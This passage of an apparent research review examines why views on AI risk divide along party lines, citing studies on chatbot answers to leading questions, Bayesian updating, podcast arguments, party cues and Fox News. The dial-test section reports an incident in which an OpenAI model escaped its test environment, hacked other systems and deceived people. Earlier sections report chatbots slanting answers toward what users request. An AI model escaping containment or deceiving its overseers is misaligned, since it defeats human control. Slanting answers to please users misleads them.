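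Users don't easily correct for the effect of a slanted query themselves. Asking people to do a second search did not help, though that study had only 130 participants. Asking them beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite query roughly halved the effect. Changing the software worked without any effort from users. In a study of beliefs about age and mental ability, 793 people asked a chatbot a question. Researchers instructed the chatbot to give some people the most relevant answer and others an answer covering several perspectives. The two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, yet they rated the answers as equally useful.

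Newer chatbots respond much more to a request for one-sided evidence than to a statement of belief. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics. In some prompts, the user stated a belief and then asked a yes/no question about it. The answers agreed with the user 43–57% of the time, depending on the topic; 50% would mean that the stated belief made no difference. In other prompts, the user also asked for reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged the belief. The answers then went in the requested direction 63–84% of the time. A model that ignored the request would give the same answer to both versions and score 50%, so these scores imply that switching from "support" to "challenge" reversed the answer in roughly a quarter of cases on climate change and two-thirds on the French Revolution.

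A chatbot may therefore give someone who says she fears AI much the same answer as anyone else, but it may give a one-sided case to someone who asks for the evidence that AI will escape human control. Nobody seems to have measured how often people ask chatbots leading questions about AI. In health conversations, *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work, in about 23% of messages asking about treatment.

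Chatbots that search the web can also repeat a user's mistake. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave models a wrong hypothesis before they began searching. Accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models. Some models failed to find or open the sources that contradicted the hypothesis, and others opened them but still gave the wrong answer.

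### Attention to what is on the page

Broader answers help only if people take in the parts they disagree with. In a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper, people read mixed evidence on capital punishment. According to Leung and Urminsky, the participants mostly acknowledged the findings that supported their own view and ignored or dismissed the rest.

Later work suggests that Carla, who knows every detail of the incident she dismisses, may be more typical than Ben. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* reports a meta-analysis in which people remembered agreeable information better in some studies but not in others. In the paper's own experiments, people often examined opposing information carefully, as they would need to in order to rebut it, and remembered it fairly well.

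What people notice may depend on skill as well as belief. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* compared health searches by a group with a negative bias and a neutral group. Members of the biased group with low health literacy spent less time on the results than the neutral group and opened fewer pages that contradicted their bias. Those with high health literacy did the opposite. Despite these differences in attention, searching changed nobody's beliefs much.

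### How the same news can divide people without bias

Carla and her colleague Dev both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. They read the same report of an AI safety incident, with equal care. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how far each of them should move:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this report if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. A 10% belief that the danger is real means odds of 1 to 9.

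Dev and Carla both start with odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, that the danger is real. Dev thinks such a report is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so his odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. Carla suspects company publicity and thinks the report is only 0.8 times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds fall to 0.8 to 9, or about 8%. After one article, they are 17 points apart. Neither has made an error in reasoning, although one of them may be wrong about the company.

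Trust in the source can produce both ratios. Suppose an honest company has a 60% chance of publishing such a report if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. A company seeking publicity has a 25% chance of publishing it if the danger is real, because it would rather hide a serious problem, and a 45% chance if it isn't, because it wants its harmless product to look powerful. The table shows how the same report affects readers who differ only in how likely they think the company is to be honest.

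| Chance that the company is honest | Chance of the report if the danger is real | Chance of the report if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 1.3 | 13% |
| 33% | 37% | 37% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 20% | 32% | 40% | 0.8 | 8% |

Dev is in the top row and Carla is in the bottom row. A reader who ignored companies' statements would stay at 10%, but a reader would become less worried only if they took an alarming statement as a sign that the product is harmless.

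Some prominent critics of AI companies come close to this view. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researcher Timnit Gebru considers talk of existential threats a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Other critics say such talk helps companies look responsible and escape regulation. A reader who accepts this has a reason to discount a company's warning, regardless of what she wants to be true.

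Evidence from a source they both trust would eventually bring Carla's and Dev's views closer together, but it could first move them further apart. If an independent institute reported a further incident and both used a ratio of 3, Dev would go to 50% and Carla to 21%, widening the gap from 17 points to 29. After four such reports, Dev would be at 96% and Carla at 88%, a gap of 8 points. A survey taken after the first report would find people like them further apart than before, even though they were moving towards the same conclusion.

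Ratios also differ for reasons other than distrust. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed newspaper articles and social media posts, and drew on 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found that people disagree about whether an AI system is a conventional tool or something closer to a mind. Someone who sees a tool might blame an "escape" on careless engineers, while someone who sees a mind might take it as a sign of what the system would do with more power.

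### Telling motivated reasoning from distrust

In motivated reasoning, the likelihood ratio a person assigns to evidence depends on whether they welcome the conclusion. If Carla reasoned this way, she would call the incident a stunt because it is alarming, but accept a reassuring report from the same company without question. Researchers could not tell from her answer to one survey whether she was doing this or honestly distrusted the company, but they could with experiments.

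A researcher could ask how Carla would react if no report appeared. If she thinks a report has a 32% chance of appearing if the danger is real and 40% if it isn't, then the chance of no report is 68% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. The absence of a report should therefore make her slightly more worried, raising her estimate that the danger is real from 10% to about 11%. If she finds both the report and its absence reassuring, she is not following Bayes' rule.

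People can reasonably doubt a source that contradicts what they have good evidence for, so if a study changes only the source's conclusion, their distrust does not by itself show bias. A researcher can instead ask each person to estimate a quantity, such as the share of AI models that failed a safety test, by giving a figure they think is as likely to be too high as too low. The person then reads a message that the true figure is higher, or that it is lower, from a source that is equally likely to be right either way. By the person's own estimate, the two messages are equally plausible, so anyone who consistently trusts the reassuring one more is being influenced by something other than the evidence.

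No published experiment appears to have done this for AI risk. On other subjects, people often accept unwelcome arguments. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had AI write messages against people's existing views. All four kinds of message changed attitudes, and a single generic argument worked almost as well as tailored or interactive ones. If people had strongly resisted unwelcome conclusions, the messages would probably have failed or backfired.

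*Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* changed people's motives directly by telling them what to aim for in an online search. Searching reduced belief in a piece of misinformation whatever the goal, and the reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe it and were told to look for confirmation. However, searching also made participants colder towards South Korea and Korean residents of Japan, so measuring only beliefs or only feelings would have missed one of the effects.

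### Where public speakers part ways on AI risk

People who argue about AI in public also draw different conclusions from much the same facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, a paper first released in 2025 and revised since, analysed episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. The episodes date from April 2018 to March 2026. The method had four steps:

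1. Two AI models independently summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third model combined their work. The models then split each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. This produced 1,943 conclusions.
2. The models labelled each premise as factual (what is or was the case), forecast (what will happen), causal (what leads to what), definitional (what a term covers) or evaluative (what is good or bad).
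3. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both.
4. Where one person could not, they looked for the premises that clashed and picked out the root disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on any other.

Koçak and colleagues call existential risk the most polarised topic in the podcast. Of 209 conclusions about it, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral. Scoring these as 1, −1 and 0 gives a variance of 0.92, out of a maximum of 1. The variance is 0.79 for jobs and 0.66 for human relationships. In Pew's 2026 survey of the American public, it was 0.43 on a similar three-point scale. The comparison is rough because Pew asked about AI in daily life and counted people rather than conclusions, but the podcast's guests seem far more divided than its potential listeners.

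The two sides' conclusions were also incompatible more often on existential risk (82% of pairs) than on jobs (37%) or relationships (26%). The next table shows the average make-up of the root disagreements.

| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecast | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Factual | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Evaluative | 11% | 7% | 30% |
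| Definitional | 4% | Under 1% | 10% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern for existential risk. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, giving engineers time to add safeguards, and thinks well-behaved AI systems could counter rogue ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that an existential risk allows no second chance. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. An observer who shares LeCun's premises could reasonably take a contained incident as evidence that safeguards work, while an observer who shares Yampolskiy's could take it as a warning. These two observers would assign the incident different likelihood ratios even if they trusted the company equally.

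Koçak and colleagues think disagreements about forecasts and causal claims may be easier to resolve than conflicts of values, because such claims are in principle open to evidence. But they also cite a project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months and barely converged.

Speakers may also leave their values unsaid. The models inferred unstated premises, including 42.5% of all evaluative premises, but these inferences are guesses about what a guest took for granted. Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments for 30 guests and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. This supports the extraction of arguments more than the sorting of disagreements, which the students did not check.

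The study covers public speakers on one podcast, not the general public. A host may invite guests because they hold strong views, which would raise the share of guests at both ends of the debate. Ordinary people may also disagree for other reasons, such as how much they trust companies or how secure their jobs are. The results are more useful as a description of the arguments people hear. An editor or a feed could reduce a three-hour interview to the sentence in which the guest sounds most certain.

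### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

People might also disagree about which AI risks matter most, with one camp worried about extinction and another about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings distract people from present harms. If the critics are right, the stories people read could sort them into these camps.

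In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction risk, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in apparent source.

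Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
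| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If reading about extinction distracted people from other harms, the table would show negative numbers. The only negative number, −0.42, narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The only significant result is the rise of 0.18 points, which suggests that reading about extinction can make people slightly more worried about other harms too. In every group in June, participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

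This is good evidence that extinction stories don't make individual readers forget about present harms, but it doesn't settle whether these stories distract governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could shift towards distant dangers even if the public's concerns don't.

The main results are averages, so they do not show whether the headlines polarised people's views. The design also removed most of the reasons people might interpret the material differently, because everyone saw the same polished style with no company or politician attached. Participants could not scroll past the material, whereas outside an experiment, the people most likely to read five articles about extinction may be those who already fear it.

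### Messages tested on conservatives and liberals

There is weak evidence that conservatives and liberals interpret the same AI risk message in similar ways. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions that this research firm held with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28–29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

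The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Engagious' summary, an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the new script worked on both liberal and conservative men and women.

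This fits the account of trust given above. Listeners who differ in how far they trust a company's chief executive respond differently to his warning, but trust matters less when they hear about a specific event. However, the firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction. It also did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement.

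Some differences between the groups remained. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures, and they worried more about China than liberals did. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey new rules or that the government could enforce them. In the July round, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so people can apparently agree about what to do without interpreting the evidence the same way.

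Engagious gives no sample size, dial scores or margins of error, and does not name a client. It aimed to find an effective message in favour of safety rules. It also tested an optimistic script and found the arguments weak, but the result might have been different if AI's supporters had written the script. Participants heard each message in a research session, without a politician or presenter from their own side telling them what to make of it.

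## Party cues as a rival explanation

Outside research sessions like those dial tests, politicians often tell people which side to take. The rival explanation is that opinion about AI divides when party leaders take opposing positions, and that it matters little whether people hear those positions through a feed, a newspaper or a neighbour.

A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about which position supporters should take. Suppose Maria, a Republican, and Joel, a Democrat, have never thought about whether states should regulate AI. Both hear that President Trump is against it. Maria may adopt his view because she usually agrees with him and doesn't want to study the bills, or because she wants to stand with her own side. Joel may become more supportive of state laws because he usually disagrees with Trump or wants to oppose the other side. Their views would then diverge even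 though they heard the same message, whereas the argument about feeds and chatbots assumes that people see different things.

### A president on both sides of an issue

A Republican who agrees with Trump may be following him, or may have supported him because they already agreed. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, separated these possibilities by using issues on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. They randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups and asked about subjects such as abortion, guns, climate change and the minimum wage (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology?*). One group read that Trump held the liberal position (for example, supporting a minimum wage above $10), another read that he held the conservative one, and a control group read only the question.

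Many people followed Trump whether the position attributed to him was liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to do so. If conservatives had held their positions mainly on principle, hearing that Trump held a liberal position should not have swayed them.

Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, repeated the experiment with 978 people and 20 issues in 2018. Several weeks earlier, they had asked each person how much they cared about each issue. They scored support as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. The table shows their results for Republicans as the number in every 100 who would have to switch sides to produce the average effect.

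| How much they care about the issue | Trump takes the liberal side | Trump takes the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16 become liberal | 3 become conservative |
| Very much | 11 become liberal | 9 become conservative |

The estimate of 3 is compatible with no effect, and the margins of error in the two rows overlap, so the effect of caring about the issue is less certain than the effect of the cue. Still, it makes sense that people who care about an issue would resist a cue that goes against their party's usual line and respond readily to one that fits it.

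AI was not among the subjects BYU News lists, but on AI most Americans probably resemble the top row. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance in March 2026, although its importance was rising faster than that of any other issue. Trump could therefore probably make Republicans either more or less cautious about AI. If AI becomes more important to them, a cue against regulation should become stronger and a cue in favour should weaken.

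It is unclear how far these results extend beyond Trump. Barber and Pope could not separate loyalty to him from loyalty to the party, and they had found a weaker effect for Barack Obama among Democrats.

### What the parties have told their supporters

Before the 2024 election, supporters of the two parties had similar priorities for AI. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports a July 2024 poll in which 48% of Trump voters and 48% of Biden voters put protecting Americans from AI's harms ahead of beating China.

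At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Republican leaders then tried twice to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, a measure known as preemption, but failed both times (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework instead. A further order on 2 June 2026 asked AI developers for voluntary measures, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

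The Democratic position seems to have formed more slowly. The Verge reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a pause on building data centres. In March 2026, people close to the party were apparently still working out what to say. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises a Blue Rose poll on AI and jobs for testing which messages move voters towards Democratic candidates.

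Republicans also got contradictory cues. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed preemption and proposed an AI "bill of rights", while the White House told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, as Politico reported in May 2026. A Trump adviser told Fortune (2025) that state governors were the leading Republicans most worried about a backlash against AI. In most states, legislators from both parties wanted to regulate AI and restrain data centres, according to Michigan Public (2026).

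A cue works only if people notice it, and by early 2026 many had not. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most trusted neither or didn't know. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) describes a January poll in which 49% of voters thought Trump's AI policy served a pro-Big Tech agenda. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, compared with 7% and 6% for immigration.

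The timing fits the cue account fairly well. Pew's partisan gap swung by 20 points between 2023 and 2026, and 16 of those points came after the 2024 survey, mostly or entirely under the new administration. But 10 of the 16 came by June 2025, before the December order. If cues were responsible, they must have been general ones, such as the president's evident enthusiasm for AI, rather than positions on particular laws.

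Republican concern also barely changed when the cues were most explicit, falling by one point between June 2025 and June 2026, while Democratic concern rose by five points. Democrats may have been reacting against Trump, following their own leaders, or losing confidence in the people in charge of AI policy. Americans tend to become more pessimistic about the national economy when the other party holds the White House, and a similar partisan response could affect views of AI even if no politician mentioned it.

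Republicans did not adopt the administration's position. In May 2026, after more than a year of official enthusiasm for AI, YouGov (2026) found that 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast. The Star-Telegram article reports that 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. Party cues may have widened the gap between the parties, but most Republicans still favoured caution on these questions.

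### OpenAI and Anthropic

Attitudes to AI companies offer another test of the party-cue explanation, because the administration embraced most of these companies but fought Anthropic. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened, while Anthropic's was 1 point.

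Anthropic had refused to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. If Republicans had grown fonder of AI companies in general, Anthropic should have benefited too. The contrast suggests that some Republicans were distinguishing between the president's friends and his opponents.

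However, a strong version of the cue account also predicts that Republicans would turn against Anthropic and Democrats would rally to it, leaving a wide gap in the other direction. Perhaps Republicans' general warmth towards AI companies offset a specific hostility to Anthropic. The rankings can't be used to check this because Anthropic entered them only in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no score from before the dispute.

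Anthropic is also less well known. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of Claude. In the Harris Poll (2026), about 325 people who are already familiar with a company rate it. If 130 of them belonged to each party and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone could move a company's partisan gap by about 5 points either way. OpenAI's rise is too large to dismiss as chance, but Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction. The pollster also revised its scoring model in 2026, which makes comparisons with 2024 less exact.

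The same poll also found a partisan difference in how people see AI's risks, which is a separate question from a company's reputation. Forty per cent of Democrats expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans.

### How legislators came to disagree

Party leaders have to take sides before they can send a cue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how that happens. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states between December 2021 and early 2022, and followed four cases of AI legislation in three states.

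Legislators from both parties agreed about AI in general. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern rather than something easy to address. They disagreed when the question touched an older dispute. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. Only about 2% of invited legislators took part. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on a gap between the parties is around 18 points. The gaps on policing and weapons are well beyond that, but the 12-point gap on job automation is within it.

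The laws show the same pattern. Illinois appears twice because its legislature returned to the subject.

| Law | Main subject of debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that scores defendants awaiting trial | Transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI that reviews job interviews on video | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment on AI in hiring | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
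| Colorado, 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Use by police and schools | Bipartisan |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can turn a question about AI into a party dispute:

1. **The definition of the problem.** Supporters of the Idaho bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, and met resistance. They then argued that nobody could see how it reached its scores, dropped a requirement to prove it free of bias, and won every vote.
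2. **The policy tool.** Republicans in Illinois accepted a duty to notify applicants, but some rejected a duty to report data to the state.
3. **The people who take part.** In the Colorado insurance debate, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce faced twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the limits on facial recognition, and the Republicans split.
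4. **The existing policy area.** Policing alone would have divided Colorado's parties, but the facial recognition bill also covered schools.

The wide partisan gap on AI's environmental harm would make sense if that issue is tied to an older dispute. Loss of control and extinction are not tied to one, so those fears may stay less partisan until somebody proposes a costly policy to address them. However, none of the four cases concerned such risks, and all predate ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe disputes fierce enough to stop a bill.

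### Beliefs about jobs before the cues

Some of the division predates the administration's cues. For a paper in *Public Opinion Quarterly* (2026), Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two co-authors surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians. They asked whether AI would complement workers or replace them, and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality. They then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group people whose answers followed similar patterns.

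*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes "complementers", who expect AI to help workers, "substituters", who expect it to replace them, "skeptics", who doubt that it will do much, and "uncertains", who don't know. Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, strict regulation of AI and limits on immigration. These beliefs about AI also predicted how people would vote, along existing party lines.

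The survey took place in November 2023, more than a year before Vance's speech, so the cues of 2025 cannot have created that alignment. People may have applied what they already thought about business, workers and government to a new subject. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, suggests that voters who do this tend to adopt their leaders' views. A single survey cannot show this without varying what leaders said, though it may be true. Borwein and colleagues argue more cautiously that politicians could easily exploit the divisions they found.

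### Experiments with political messages about AI

The best test of party cues on AI would copy Barber and Pope's design by attaching a leader's name to opposing positions on a specific risk. The closest experiments include only part of this design.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages without a party label. The experiment ran in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy, and the rest read no statement. An optimistic statement reduced the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 percentage points, and a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points.

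Much of the change came from people whose existing views clashed with the statement they read. Optimists became more concerned about job losses after reading the pessimistic statement, and pessimists became less concerned after reading the optimistic one. The effects did not differ significantly between people on the left and right. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share who chose a balanced petition over one strongly for or against the technology. When the researchers contacted 2,991 participants about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

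Politicians' arguments about AI can therefore bring people together, at least briefly, when they don't know the politician's party. If the same statement divided people once it carried Trump's name, the cause would be the name rather than the argument, but Battiston and colleagues did not test that. They did find that the statements increased polarisation in some groups, including people over 65 and those whose jobs are highly exposed to AI.

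Toscano and Stone did include party labels, but they studied how candidates' positions affect votes rather than how party affects people's positions. In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, they asked whether people would be more or less likely to support a Democratic or Republican candidate who took a particular stance on AI, and assigned the party and the stance at random. In the most strongly Republican states, Trump voters appeared willing to penalise Republican candidates who sided with the president in supporting preemption, while Republican voters in Democratic states favoured such candidates. However, people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and the Institute for Family Studies, which published the results, campaigns against preemption.

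*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some people that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively and told others that Republican candidates had, then asked them about regulating or halting AI development. That design tests reactions to a party's conduct. A voter could condemn a fake video made by her own party without learning anything about its position on AI.

### Jobs, power bills and incidents

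People may simply be reacting to events. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that the real share of jobs lost is probably smaller, but even a small share could produce the 27% figure. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 2% of voters said AI had already taken their job. If that rate applied to everyone and each person thought of themselves and 15 acquaintances, the chance of knowing at least one case would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%.

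Events explain changes that both parties share well. Opposition to data centres rose in both parties in 2026, as we would expect if people were worried about local building plans and electricity bills. Events don't explain as well why Republican concern about AI fell after 2023 while Democratic concern rose, since members of both parties pay for electricity and can lose their jobs.

They could still divide the parties if they affected Democrats more. Axios points out that young voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs, but this can't explain much of the partisan gap. In the Harris poll, 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials, the most optimistic generation. Even if Generation Z's share of Democrats were 10 percentage points higher than its share of Republicans, and millennials' share were 10 points lower,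 age would account for about 1 point of the 8-point partisan gap on careers.

Leaders can also shape how people interpret an event. A higher electricity bill may turn one voter against AI companies and another against the governor, depending on whom each voter's party blames. Both the event and the party cue are then needed to explain the change in opinion.

### How to tell the accounts apart

If party cues drive the division, the partisan gap should grow among people who follow politics, whether they get their news from television, newspapers or X. If feeds and chatbots drive it, the gap should grow most among people who use them heavily, including those who pay little attention to politics.

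Barber and Pope's result seems to contradict the first prediction, because people who knew little about politics were among the most responsive to Trump's cues. But their experiment delivered the cue to everyone. In ordinary life, people also have to hear it:

**share who change = share who hear the cue × share of hearers who follow it**

| Attention to politics (invented figures) | Hear the cue | Follow it if they hear it | Change their view |
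|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Medium | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| Low | 15% | 50% | 8% |

In this example, inattentive people are the most easily led but the least likely to change their views, and the largest change is among people who pay moderate attention. Researchers should therefore not expect the gap to grow steadily with attention.

The two accounts can both be right, because a feed may affect whose cues a person hears. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's algorithm in 2023 led users to follow more conservative activists, and those activists could later tell them what to think about AI. When a party's leaders disagree, feeds could also divide the party's supporters. If Maria's feed shows DeSantis defending state laws and her neighbour's shows Trump attacking them, two loyal Republicans may end up on opposite sides.

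Party cues can also change how persuasive chatbots are. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a misconception about economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive when people had read that it was biased against their party. A leader who calls a chatbot partisan could therefore weaken its influence among one party's supporters only, along with any tendency it has to bring the two sides' views closer together.

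The table shows where each account predicts the largest growth in the partisan gap.

| Account | Follows politics, rarely uses feeds or chatbots | Follows politics, uses them heavily | Ignores politics, uses them heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party cues | Large | Large | Small |
| Feeds and chatbots | Small | Large | Large |
| Feeds that deliver cues | Moderate | Large | Moderate |
| Events | Depends on who is affected | Depends on who is affected | Depends on who is affected |

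Pew's figures by party and ideology are not enough to choose between them. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans changed most, and they probably follow politics more closely than moderates do, as the cue account requires. But people at the political extremes are also the most likely to use chatbots for news, so the same figures fit the second row.

Annenberg's 2026 polling comes closer to what is needed, because it surveyed many of the same people twice and recorded their party and their use of AI. A decisive study would also record how closely people follow politics and where they hear about AI, and would start before the next major political dispute over AI.

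An experiment could separate the effect of the cue from that of the medium. Researchers could tell some Republicans, truthfully, that Trump wants to limit state AI laws and others that DeSantis opposes such limits, and deliver each message as a post in a feed, a chatbot's answer or a newspaper paragraph. If opinions moved toward the named politician's position in all three formats, the medium would matter little once people had heard the cue. The experiment would still not show how often feeds or chatbots deliver that cue.

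## How the case compares with earlier media and earlier technologies

Researchers have already debated how cable news and the internet affect partisan division. They have also asked why Americans split along party lines over climate change but not over genetically modified food. None of this work measured views on AI risk, so its value here depends on how closely the older cases resemble this one.

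| | Cable news | Ranked feeds | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the content | Editors and hosts | Software, from what other people post | A model, in reply to the user's question |
| Do people see the same thing? | Yes, if they watch the same channel | No | Partly: answers vary with the question and sometimes with the user |
| What pays for it | Cable companies' fees and advertising | Mostly advertising | Subscriptions and business customers, with some advertising |
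| Does it answer back? | No | Other users do | Yes |
| Do its makers have a stake in AI risk? | Little | Often | Always |

A slanted cable channel pulls all its viewers the same way, so it divides the public only if people with different views choose different channels. A feed or a chatbot could divide people who use the same product.

The last row of the table shows that AI is unusual because Google, Meta and the owner of X and Grok build the technology in dispute and also run both feeds and chatbots. Oil companies had a stake in the dispute over climate change, and seed companies had one in the dispute over modified crops, but neither owned the channels through which most people heard about the subject. Oil companies also had an obvious reason to play down the danger. It is less clear whether AI companies' stake leads them to play down the danger or to emphasise it, since some heads of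 AI companies warn of catastrophe themselves.

### The arrival of Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative channel, in October 1996. Towns got it at different times, depending partly on when their cable company struck a deal to carry it. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), treated this uneven arrival as a natural experiment. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband offered Fox News in 32.5% of the sampled towns it served, and Adelphia in 7.5%.

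In a study of 9,256 towns, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. The same comparison showed no effect for elections before Fox News existed, so the channel had not simply gone to towns that were already turning Republican. They put the national effect at about 200,000 votes and estimate that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers. The range is wide mostly because they counted viewers in different ways.

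This was a shift towards one party, which is not necessarily polarisation. The effect was smaller in Republican congressional districts, so Fox may have made Republican and Democratic areas vote slightly more alike. Some of the shift came from higher turnout among conservatives in Democratic districts, which doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind.

Once nearly every cable system carried Fox, researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used channel numbers instead. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and new channels often took whichever number was free. Lowering Fox's number by a typical amount (one standard deviation) added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week and raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among the people it induced to watch. Fox's cable number did not predict how an area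 had voted in 1996 or how much local satellite subscribers, whose channel numbers were the same nationwide, watched Fox.

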